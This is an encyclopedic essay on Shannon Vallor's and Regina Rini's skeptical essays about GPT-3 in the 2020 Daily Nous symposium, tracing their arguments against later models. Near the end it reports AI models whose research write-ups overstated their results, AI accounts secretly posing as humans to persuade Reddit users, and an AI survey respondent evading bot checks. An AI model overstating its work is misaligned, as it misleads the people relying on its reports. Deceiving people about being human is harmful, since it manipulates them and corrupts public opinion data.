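# Shannon Vallor and Regina Rini on GPT-3 and understanding: the skeptical essays in the 2020 Daily Nous symposium

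## GPT-3 and the Daily Nous symposium of July 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, which can then generate text. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened a test version to outside users in June. In July the philosophy site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, nine short essays on what the system was and how it might affect public life. Two contributors took skeptical positions that people still argue over. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, denied that GPT-3 could understand anything. Regina Rini, a moral philosopher at York University in Toronto, denied that it was a mind but did not quite accept that it was just a machine. The editor of Daily Nous recalled, after ChatGPT had made such systems famous, that most of the site's readers had not heard of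 GPT-3 when the essays appeared.

### How GPT-3 worked

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. OpenAI trained it on text that people had already written, so the right answer was always at hand, and adjusted the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to shrink the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

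where $x_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A token that the model rated unlikely adds a lot to the sum; one that it rated nearly certain adds almost nothing. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again.

Only the scale of this was new in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, ten times the parameters of any earlier model that used its whole network on every token. It was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from a second set of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

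GPT-3 surprised people with how much it could do without further training. Earlier systems usually needed thousands of labeled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence alone, and the most likely continuation was a French sentence. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, and the model's parameters did not change. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples, ahead of systems that other researchers had trained specially for it. Yet GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in the fridge, and contradicted itself over long passages. Its makers also could not tell whether it learned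 a new task from the examples or only recognized one from its training.

GPT-3 also had no memory from one session to the next. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, and it could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, perhaps 1,500 English words. It handled only text, so it could not process images, look anything up or carry out actions. Brown and colleagues wrote that such models lack "a large amount of context about the world" and that pure prediction would probably hit limits. They suggested learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images. Development over the next six years broadly followed these suggestions.

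### From text predictor to assistant and agent

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it treats an instruction as more text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They first train it on examples of instructions with good answers. Then people rank alternative answers, a separate network learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the model toward answers that the network scores highly. OpenAI used this process to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the experiments in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

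Post-training has since expanded well beyond how a model behaves in conversation. Barolo describes models that write out their reasoning before they answer and that developers reward for correct answers in mathematics and coding. Other training teaches a model to use tools. When asked about the weather in Vienna, for example, the model produces a structured request, a program runs it, and the result goes back into the text that the model works from. An agent is a system that repeats this loop until it finishes a task.

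The gaps in memory and action have narrowed too. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. By 2026 OpenAI was also testing whether that memory was updated as time passed, so that an upcoming birthday party would be remembered as a past one after its date. In 2024 its rival Anthropic offered a trial version of an agent that operates a computer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use and browsing among the model's strengths. Later that month OpenAI documented always-on agents that run on the same model.

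The line between base model and agent is less sharp than this history suggests. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of two recent model families on a test of repairing real software. One of the base models already edited code and ran tests in a large fraction of its attempts, but it recovered badly from mistakes and often failed to finish. The other mostly got stuck exploring the files. The comparison is rough because the base and post-trained models ran inside different supporting software, and a base model of 2026 is very different from GPT-3. Still, pre-training seems to partly supply some abilities that post-training then makes reliable.

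Vallor and Rini were writing about a base model. What they and others wrote about its lack of memory or inability to act does not automatically apply to the agents of 2026. Their points about learning from human writing may be more applicable, since predicting text is still the first stage of training, although many current models also learn from images and sound.

### The symposium

Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York in England and at Harvard, guest-edited the symposium. Zimmermann told readers to expect "not fully worked out position papers but rather brief thoughts" and thanked the contributors for writing on very short notice. The essays are only several hundred words each, so an omission in one is weak evidence of a gap in its author's view. They also contain small errors. One contributor said GPT-3 had 98 layers, and another said it was trained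 on 45 terabytes of text, which was the size of the web data before filtering and greatly exaggerates the increase over its predecessor, GPT-2.

The nine essays fell into three groups. "Consciousness and Intelligence" contained essays by David Chalmers of New York University, Amanda Askell of OpenAI and Carlos Montemayor of San Francisco State University. Rini's essay was in "Power, Justice, Language", with Zimmermann's own essay on bias and social injustice and Justin Khoo's argument for regulating bots to protect free speech. Vallor's was in "Creativity, Humanity, Understanding", with essays by Henry Shevlin of Cambridge and C. Thi Nguyen, who worried that companies would train art-making AI toward whatever is easy to measure, such as hours of viewing.

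Neither Vallor's essay nor Rini's appeared under the heading about minds. The placement suits Rini's essay, which is mostly about what happens to public conversation once machine-made text fills it. It is a little misleading for Vallor's essay, in which Vallor directly attacks the idea that opened the symposium, that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence.

### Hints of intelligence, and doubts about the question

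Chalmers, best known for work on consciousness, thought that GPT-3 was showing "hints of general intelligence" because it could write stories, produce computer code and play passable chess, whereas earlier systems had done well only in single domains such as game-playing. Chalmers also gave the example of Melanie Mitchell, who had spent years as a fellow student building a program to solve letter puzzles: if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to? Mitchell had now tried such puzzles on GPT-3. It was not as good as Mitchell's program, but it did a reasonable job, with answers such as iijjll, though no one had trained it for them. To Chalmers this suggested a possible "mindless path" to general intelligence, in which training only analyzes the statistics of language, but doing that really well requires some general abilities.

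"The big question is understanding," Chalmers wrote, and he did not conclude that GPT-3 had it. The obstacle, in his view, was that GPT-3 never connected its words to perception and action. He left open whether it could grasp happiness or anger through statistical connections between words, and he expected GPT-3 and its successors to force philosophers to break the concept of understanding into parts. He also thought that engineers might couple language models to mechanisms that overcome their limits, and the builders of AI agents later did roughly that.

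Askell, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, had the closest connection to the model of anyone in the group. She tested it on "Roish", a language she had made up, and it picked up the rule from the examples. She had begun to doubt that anyone could easily tell whether a model was generalizing or combining things it had already seen. She declined to say whether GPT-3 understood anything until someone offered a way to tell models that understand from models that don't, and a more precise account of understanding, such as whether it requires words that refer to the world or data other than text. Any skeptic has to meet this demand, and Vallor at least tries to in her essay.

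Askell also reported that GPT-3 had no stable identity or beliefs across prompts, which helps the skeptics' case. Given the prompt "I'm Sarah and I like science", it continued as Sarah and praised science. When it was prompted as Bob, who thought science was nonsense, it continued as Bob. The inconsistency presumably arose because a great many different people had written its training text.

Montemayor started from communication between living creatures, arguing that language serves needs that only an agent in an environment has. It also depends on joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and each has expectations of the other. On this view, GPT-3 was still far from having the attention routines that real communication needs.

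The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in a long comment under the essays. The central innovation in networks like GPT-3 is a mechanism engineers call attention, which gives some earlier words more weight than others when the model predicts the next one. In his example, a user writes that Bob has died and that they used to play Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 answers that Bob was a great man, and the user objects that Bob was a dog. The correction should shift the weights toward "Frisbee" and change everything that follows, much as it would redirect a human listener. Buckner had no access to GPT-3 and asked others to try it. Even if it works as described, the example shows a system responding to correction within a text. Montemayor meant two parties attending to something outside the text, so the reply does not answer his point. It does count against the contributors who called GPT-3's processing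 mindless without examining how it works.

Shevlin wrote about GPT-3's effect on its users. In a mock interview he set up with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, the simulated Pratchett said it was scared and pleaded for help. Shevlin knew how the system worked and was sure it was not sentient, but he still felt a twinge of obligation. He thought people would eventually form lasting attachments to such systems and perhaps demand rights for them.

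Vallor and Rini resisted views that other contributors to the symposium held, but neither names any of them, so their essays should not be read as rebuttals. Zimmermann made the connection explicit a month later in *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, a summary for a Princeton research center, which places Vallor's denial immediately after Chalmers's question about understanding.

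### Performance, understanding, meaning and consciousness

Much of the argument over GPT-3, then and since, conflates four questions: whether a system performs well, whether it understands, whether its words mean anything, and whether it is conscious. Answering one does not settle the others.

Performance is the easiest to measure, though not from the samples that circulated in 2020, because users who posted GPT-3's replies to the symposium usually ran it a few times and kept the best result. Chalmers did the same with a reader's questions, running them two or three times until the model produced answers he could endorse. A score on a fixed test such as TriviaQA avoids that problem.

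A model might get a good score without understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. Its replies would be excellent, but few people would credit it with understanding. Bad performance is also inconclusive. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, presented a series of the model's mistakes as illustrations of its "lack of comprehension". The mistakes were real evidence about GPT-3, but an argument based on them alone would weaken with every model that stopped making them.

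The question is hard partly because people mean different things by "understanding". Potts, Icard and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), separated what understanding is from how anyone could reliably tell that a model had it, and concluded that skepticism about future models might be premature. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), went further and dropped the word. They asked instead about semantic competence, the ability to use and interpret the meanings of expressions. One part of this is being able to define a word like "chair" and draw inferences from sentences about chairs, and the other is being able to recognize a chair. A system trained only on text might do very well at the first while its ability to connect words to objects remained in doubt.

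Whether the words mean anything is a separate question, and Millière and Buckner approach it through an old distinction between what a sentence means in a language and what a speaker means by it. GPT-3's sentences plainly had meaning in the first sense, since an English reader could follow them. The second sense is harder to apply. In their example, "She left the company in a strong position," either the company or the woman who left could be in the strong position. A human author would usually have meant one or the other. If a model wrote the sentence and the context didn't settle it, there may be no fact about which it meant, because the model may have had no intention of communicating a thought to anyone. Khoo denied in his essay that bots have such intentions.

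Finally, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that understanding requires consciousness. Chalmers treated the two as separate questions. He was open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious, and so to the idea that GPT-3 was too, in a far simpler way than people are, but he still thought its lack of perception and action was an obstacle to understanding. Vallor's argument is about understanding and does not depend on whether GPT-3 is conscious. She starts by granting that GPT-3 can do a good deal.

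## Vallor: understanding as lifelong shared work

Vallor grants that GPT-3 writes interesting stories, clever songs and working code, but likens it to a bullshitter who gets through a first job interview on borrowed phrases. In her view, OpenAI got these results by brute force, and no amount of good writing would show that the model understands anything. She writes that "Understanding is not an act but a labor," and that GPT-3 has no part in that labor.

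### The argument

By labor Vallor means the work people do together, daily and for their whole lives, to build and repair the connections that tie them to other people, things, times and places. Those connections make up what she calls a world. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand is to take part in this lifelong, shared work.
2. Only something with a history can take part, because the work consists of building on earlier efforts.
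3. GPT-3 has no history. It generates each text afresh, with no connection to anything it generated before.
4. So GPT-3 does not understand.
5. Intelligence depends on this work, and without it intelligence fails in just the ways that GPT-3 fails.
6. A more powerful version of GPT-3 would still have no part in the work.
7. So the next version will fail in the same ways.

Steps 1 to 4 could be true simply because of how Vallor uses the word "understanding", but steps 5 to 7 could not. Vallor denies that she is moving the goalposts and calls understanding "a basic, functional component of intelligence", which means that a machine without it should do worse at something. Steps 5 to 7 are riskier because the performance of later machines can prove them wrong.

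Vallor allows that something other than animal mechanisms could in principle produce understanding. She objects only that nothing in GPT-3's design does so, even in a GPT-3 "turned up to eleven". Her forecast can therefore be read narrowly, as saying that a bigger text predictor of the same design will fail to understand, or broadly, as saying that OpenAI's next products will fail too. The narrow forecast never got a clean test, because OpenAI soon added post-training as well as size.

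The contrast between performing and understanding comes from Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was a famous philosophical attack on early AI. Dreyfus argued that people rely on bodily skill and a background familiarity with the world that nobody can fully write down as rules. Vallor admits that his work offers "many soft targets for legitimate criticism" but credits him with seeing that AI's real hurdle was understanding. Only part of his argument applies to GPT-3, which did not run on handwritten rules. Vallor keeps the idea that understanding is a way of being involved in a world.

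She also cites a related distinction from *The Shape of Actions* (1998), by Harry Collins and Martin Kusch. Vallor calls an action mimeographic if it consists of a particular form of behavior, as marching does. She calls it polymorphic if it gets its identity from a social setting, so that very different behaviors can count as the same action. For example, people can greet a colleague with a wave, a nod or a mild insult, and which of these works depends on who the two of them are. Vallor objects that GPT-3 handles essay writing as if it were a mimeographic action.

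### GPT-3's essay on consciousness

Vallor's main example is a text GPT-3 produced when the philosopher Raphaël Millière asked it "Can AI Be Conscious?" According to Vallor, the text reversed its position every few sentences. A human author would try to develop a single position that could survive questions from particular readers. GPT-3 had no position to defend and nobody to defend it to, so it produced text that broadly resembled an essay about AI consciousness.

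The reversals in GPT-3's essay support the argument less than they first appear to. GPT-3 had no memory between sessions, but while it was generating the essay, its input included everything it had written so far, unless the essay outgrew the model's input limit. The reversals therefore came from poor use of that text. Better prediction should also reduce such mistakes, since human essayists seldom change sides every few sentences. A stronger model could presumably learn to avoid them even without memory between sessions.

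Vallor could reply that even a consistent essay from such a model wouldn't be an attempt to persuade anyone. That seems right about GPT-3, but this reply gives up the link between missing understanding and bad performance, which step 5 depends on.

### The Noema version

Noema magazine published a longer version of Vallor's essay, *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, in February 2021. It begins with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's 1911 remark that civilization advances by extending the number of important operations that people can perform without thinking. Vallor readily applies this to pocket calculators, but she asks which thoughts people should go on having for themselves.

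The new version has better examples. Vallor compares GPT-3 to someone who reached the flanks of Everest by catapult. She also imagines a songbird that tunefully mimics a human lullaby, and a new father who sings his own variation on the lullaby his mother once sang to him. The father may sing worse than the bird, but only he understands what a lullaby is for and how this one reached him. The lullaby illustrates Vallor's idea of understanding better than Millière's essay does, because it doesn't depend on the mimic making mistakes.

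Vallor also quietly changed the argument. In 2020 she called the labor of understanding a component of "intelligence" and predicted that the next version of GPT-3 would fail without it. In 2021 she called it a component of "human intelligence" and dropped the prediction, instead expecting "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence" to replace GPT-3. This considerable retreat was probably wise, but she still treats GPT-3's blunders, such as muddling cause and effect in a story about a broken window, as signs that it cannot take part in the labor at all. If machines can become robust without understanding, the blunders were poor evidence that GPT-3 lacked it.

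Much of the Noema essay is about people. Vallor thinks online extremist communities sound disturbingly like a conversation among similarly trained GPT-3s: they repeat themselves, mix fact with fantasy, and become unable to build a shared picture of the world with outsiders. She blames governments that defunded education, culture and democratic institutions, and she worries less about when machines will understand than about whether people still will by then. Her account implies that having a history is not enough for understanding, since the members of these communities have a lifetime of memories and are still losing the ability to understand.

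### *The AI Mirror* and later statements

Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) uses a mirror as its metaphor instead of the anvil. In her lecture at Edinburgh, she compares the training algorithm to the polished glass, the data to the light, and the model's answers to the reflection. She says a reflection of a mind "does not think", just as a reflection of a flame does not burn. Her idea of understanding as labor reappears in a new form in *Inaugural Lecture*, where she returns to the catapult, this time with a robot flying to the summit, and says that thinking is an open-ended process and not an event.

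In the book, Vallor also describes the shared part of the labor more exactly, using the phrase "space of reasons," which she borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. *AI & relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post on the book, quotes her explanation that being in this space means being able to hear, identify, offer and evaluate reasons, usually with other people. These skills need practice, so Vallor fears "moral de-skilling" if people hand too many decisions to machines.

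Vallor's position on machines hardened in one respect. In the Noema essay, she said that GPT-3 lacked sentience, self-awareness and free will, and described understanding as a further thing it lacked. By the time Nautilus interviewed her for *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), she treated experience as part of thinking itself, saying that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". She told Nautilus that she was not opposed in principle to the idea of machine minds but didn't think anyone was building them. The change makes her view harder to test, because anyone can check whether engineers have given a model a history, but there is no agreed way to check for experience.

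Vallor's later talks are no less critical. In an April 2025 talk, reported in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Looking into the AI Mirror with Professor Shannon Vallor* (2025), she said a reflection of a mind "can't think independently". Her concern has also shifted from people losing the habit of understanding to what chatbots do to their users. In the abstract of another talk, she warns of harms ranging from cognitive deskilling to delusions and suicides.

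### Objections

Buckner's comment under the symposium complained that several contributors made GPT-3 sound like a heap of simple statistics. He wrote that the model builds dozens of internal representations of every word in its input and of how the words relate across a whole document. He thought that these, if not human worlds, were at least on the way to neighborhoods made of text. This is a fair complaint about Vallor's picture of what was "under the hood", and later research on models' internals has given it more support. But it doesn't answer step 3, because a model can build a rich representation of one document and keep none of it for the next.

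Buckner ended the same comment with a more serious challenge to Vallor's argument. He suggested combining GPT-3 with other modules: a memory for important events in its own past interactions, a running account of itself that would influence all its predictions, a controller to choose between actions, and a component for modeling other people's minds. Vallor's concession leaves room for such a system. It would not just be a more powerful GPT-3, and her essay gives no reason to think it would fail.

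In *Understanding is not an act but a Labor*, Downes (2023), who writes about education technology, preferred Vallor's framing of understanding as labor to the usual claims that models lack a model of the world or cannot reach the meaning behind words. But he saw nothing in such labor that put it beyond AI, and noted that people had already built versions of GPT-3 with memory. Vallor had conceded that such labor was not beyond AI in principle, so Downes disagreed with her less than he supposed.

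Downes's other, more interesting argument is that GPT-3 is a snapshot of a long training history, so Vallor's complaint is like saying that a book cannot learn, which is "true, but irrelevant, given what produced it". Training does build on itself, since each adjustment starts from the results of earlier ones. But the comparison also works against him, because a book is the product of somebody's labor of understanding, and nobody concludes that the book understands. He would need to show that training is more like writing a book than printing one.

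The blogger Idiomdrottning, in *Re: The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, shares Vallor's low opinion of GPT-3 but dismisses this argument as a matter of definition, "100% empty semantics", because it switches between labor as a process that extends over time and labor as effort. The objection holds for one claim in Noema, where Vallor says that GPT-3 completed Millière's essay effortlessly and treats this as a sign that it did not understand. Fluent experts also write easily, so her argument needs the process, and effort adds nothing to it.

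The more general charge is only partly right. Step 1 stipulates a quite demanding meaning for "understanding", but steps 5 to 7 are claims about the world. Recent academic work has mostly stopped looking for the one correct definition. *Machine understanding* (2026), a paper in a cognitive science journal, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommends that researchers specify the system, the target and the relation. Vallor's system is GPT-3 by itself, her target is a whole shared world, and her relation is participation. Someone who says that an agent with memory understands a piece of software has changed all three, and so may not be contradicting her. Millière and Buckner, the two philosophers who supplied Vallor's example and the longest reply to the symposium, now write on the subject together. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they trace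 such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which is one reason better models haven't ended them.

### A person who cannot form new memories

Some people with brain injuries can no longer form lasting memories. Henry Molaison, who lost this ability after surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation. If someone tells a person with this condition that the kettle is hot, they will understand, though they may forget it within minutes. If understanding required continuing work that builds on recent efforts, they shouldn't be able to understand the warning.

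Vallor could answer that the person learned to speak, and learned what kettles are, over years of life with other people, and still has the results. But this changes the premise by making past labor enough for present understanding, and GPT-3's fixed parameters also hold the results of a past process. To deny that GPT-3 understands, Vallor would have to say that the person took part in the shared work, while GPT-3 only absorbed the written traces of other people's work.

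That is a reasonable thing to say, and may be what she meant, but it makes the argument depend on whether a system has ever been a participant rather than on whether it has a memory. It also suggests limiting the claim. Understanding a friend, a trade or a field of research takes years and needs regular repair, and a person who can't form new memories will gradually lose touch with all of them. Vallor's account fits that kind of understanding much better than it fits following a sentence about a kettle, which takes only a moment.

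### The forecast and the machines of 2026

If Vallor was right in 2020, a machine that takes no part in the labor of understanding should be bad at holding a position through a long piece of work, building on its own past, and answering to other people. The evidence since then differs for each of these three predictions.

Mathematics is a harsh test of whether a system can hold a consistent position, because one contradiction ruins a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). A system that reversed itself every few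 sentences could not have produced this work. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem, so it apparently did not need a long shared history with anyone to keep an argument consistent. On the broad reading, this part of the forecast was wrong. The results also count against the claim in Vallor's lecture that models can only mirror thoughts people have already had.

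Models do less well when no proof checker is there to check their work. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. This failure is closer to what Vallor had in mind when she described a position that holds steady under questioning, because the models' claims did not hold up against their own data. It differs from the failure in Millière's essay, since a write-up can be consistent and still claim more than the experiments support. Human researchers also oversell their results, so the finding doesn't show that understanding is absent. It does show that staying consistent and keeping claims in line with the evidence are separate abilities, and that models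 have made more progress on consistency.

Step 3 is false of many current products, which do keep a history. The self-updating memory that OpenAI has tested in ChatGPT is a small example of the repair Vallor describes. An agent that spends hours on a piece of software has to build on its own earlier changes and fix the ones that broke something. Usually these systems save text and feed it back into the model, whose parameters stay the same. Vallor could object that keeping such a record is not the same as living a life. But she wrote that GPT-3 was "untethered to its previous efforts", and that is not true of these systems. She was right that size alone would not connect a model to its earlier work, since developers had to add that ability. Buckner's comment was a better guide to what they would add.

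Vallor's argument holds up best where it concerns answering to a community. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). But the committee said that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on, a complaint that Douglas, Gross and colleagues set out in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026).

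A proof can be checked without knowing who did the earlier work, but mathematicians use credit to find out where an idea came from, whom to ask about it and whose other results to read. Giving credit is very nearly what Vallor means by maintaining the bonds that tie people to others and to the past, and in this case people had to do it. The missing credit may have been OpenAI's fault as much as the model's, though, and human authors often slight their predecessors too. Nothing obvious prevents an agent from answering referees and correcting its citations, either. But mathematicians who leave out a colleague have a reputation to lose and a relationship to mend, and here the reputation and the relationship were OpenAI's, not the model's.

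## Rini: GPT-3 as a summary of what people write

Vallor asked what GPT-3 lacked, while Rini, in *The Digital Zeitgeist Ponders Our Obsolescence*, asks where its words come from, and then what will happen to human conversation when programs like it are everywhere. She assumes that GPT-3 has no mind, and she offers no theory of understanding.

Rini expected that once programs like GPT-3 wrote convincingly, people would revive an old argument over whether a talking computer is an emerging self or an overrated answering machine. She thought this choice left something out. She wrote that GPT-3 is "not a mind, but it is also not entirely a machine", because it is a statistical abstraction from what millions of people have written. Its output is "only us speaking", in a refracted form, and typing a prompt is the closest anyone has come to addressing the zeitgeist.

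This is a fairly good description of a base model, which only learns to continue text as human writers did. It also fits Askell's results with the Sarah and Bob prompts, and it explains why Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon.

"Not entirely a machine" is harder to accept, because a census table also summarizes millions of people and is still entirely a table. Rini presumably meant that the word "machine" obscures the human source of what GPT-3 produces. The philosopher Anna Strasser (2024) goes further, arguing that language models fall between persons and things and that philosophy has no word for what they are. But Strasser's argument is about how people interact with these systems, while Rini's is about where the text comes from.

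Most people do not seem tempted by the idea of a digital self. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. They thought AI systems were better able to plan and act than inanimate objects but less able than ants, and that ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

### Whose zeitgeist?

Rini's "us" covers some people much better than others. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Brown and colleagues gave more weight to sources they considered better, so the model was trained on all of Wikipedia about 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered web crawl. Their filter favored web pages that resembled Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users had recommended. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt a filter of this kind in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran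 it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Changing the filter would not add people who write nothing online.

Zimmermann agreed with Rini that GPT-3 had learned from "us", but drew a different lesson. GPT-3 favored words such as "bubbly" and "naughty" for women, and "lazy" but also "fantastic" for men. Given humanity's record on justice, Zimmermann saw no reason to treat closeness to human writing as the goal.

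Still, GPT-3 could imitate different groups of people when asked. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023), wrote short first-person descriptions based on real respondents to American election surveys, and had GPT-3 complete each one with a vote for president. The completions correlated at about 0.9 with the votes the respondents reported. This comes close to a direct test of Rini's image, and GPT-3 did well, though the descriptions included party membership, which is enough to predict most of the votes.

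### One designed character

Post-training changes whose opinions a model reflects. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of models that developers had trained further on human feedback shifted toward those of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans. One of these models was no longer summarizing the public when it put almost all its probability on a single answer, as it often did, even where every real group was divided.

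Developers now choose much of the resulting personality. Askell later became head of "character training" at Anthropic, as Skorburg (2025) noted on Daily Nous in *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude*. Anthropic described an early version of the method in *Claude's Character* (2024). Its staff wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity. The model then generated messages that a user might send, wrote several answers to each, and ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings for further training, so a few people at one company had a large influence on the model's voice.

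The other voices remain, however. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two co-authors think of a language model as playing roles drawn from all of its training text. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses their view and explains much of post-training as an attempt to keep the model in one role, such as the helpful assistant. The model can still slip into others. On this account, the assistant is made from the zeitgeist, which seems about right. Rini's image describes that material well but is a poor description of the assistant.

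### New theorems and old words

The phrase "only us speaking" seems hard to apply to a model that proves new theorems, and taken literally it was already false of GPT-3. A line fitted through data points also passes through points that nobody measured, and a model fitted to text likewise assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody wrote. GPT-3 could apply the grammar of Askell's invented language, which was in no one's writing. Rini's word "refracted" allows for some of this.

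The mathematics that language models do in 2026 is a more serious problem for the image. Developers now reward models for correct answers, which need not be likely ones. Correctness doesn't depend on what people wrote, so a model can learn methods that were rare or absent in its training text. The models' proofs still use human notation and build on human theorems, but so do proofs by human mathematicians. If the image fits the models' proofs, it fits nearly everything anyone writes and explains little about language models in particular.

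The best-known later view resembling Rini's faces a similar problem. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in March 2025, Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued against treating these models as intelligent agents. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use what others have learned. Like Rini, they attributed the output to other people, but they said more than she did about what such a summary is good for. Farrell's post describes culture as a store of formulas, conventions and stereotypes, which a model can combine at great scale.

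Gopnik and two other colleagues had earlier argued that a model that learns only from text should be better at passing on knowledge than at adding to it, because it cannot discover new causes by acting on the world, as children do. The new theorems count against a broad version of this claim, but less against the part about causes, because a proof checker can give a model feedback without any contact with the physical world. Agents that run experiments do get some of that contact, so the argument applies less to them.

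The literary scholar Leif Weatherby raises another objection in *Language Machines* (2025), which Farrell contrasts with Gopnik's view. Weatherby accepts that language models produce culture but denies that its value depends on a connection to the physical world. He argues that words get meaning from their relations to other words within a language, and that a model captures much of that system. His objection also applies to Rini, who treats writing as the expression of what was already in people's minds and GPT-3 as a blurred copy of it. If Weatherby is right, people's thoughts were partly products of the same system, and there was never a purely human original to copy. Rini's phrase "us speaking" would then be stranger than she intended. But Weatherby still needs to explain how words connect to things at all, and Gopnik has a better answer to that.

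### Four forecasts

Rini made her forecasts loosely, with a time scale of "decades? years?", so they are hard to refute. Four are definite enough to check.

Rini expected that bots would soon pass unnoticed online. Most online exchanges between strangers are short and practical, so people who got the directions or the argument they wanted would not bother to check whether they were dealing with a person or an "all-electronic statistical parrot". She thought it hardly mattered whether a bot could pass an unrestricted Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

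By 2025 models could pass a short version of that test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a young, internet-savvy person, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%. Because these participants were trying to identify the machine, the test was harder for the program than anything Rini had in mind.

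A case closer to her forecast came from Reddit about five years later, and it showed that Rini was right on this point. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for several months on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (404 Media, April 2025) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counselor. The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them.

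Rini was wrong, at least so far, to expect that people would stop caring whether a person or a machine wrote what they read. The forum's users were furious, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish. In the Pew Research Center's survey *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (September 2025), 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people. About half had little or no confidence that they could. A writer for the Prindle Institute describes wondering more and more whether there is a person behind an email or an online comment. That is one person's experience, but it is closer to the Pew results than the calm acceptance Rini predicted. She may still be right that people seldom check, because even people who care a great deal may have no practical way to find out.

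Her third forecast was that synthetic opinions would fill social media and alter people's sense of what the public thinks. There is plenty of evidence that this could happen. Westwood, in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), built an AI respondent that kept a consistent made-up identity through a questionnaire and passed 99.8% of the checks survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. Westwood calculated that a few dozen such respondents could have flipped the predicted winner in major national polls before the 2024 American election.

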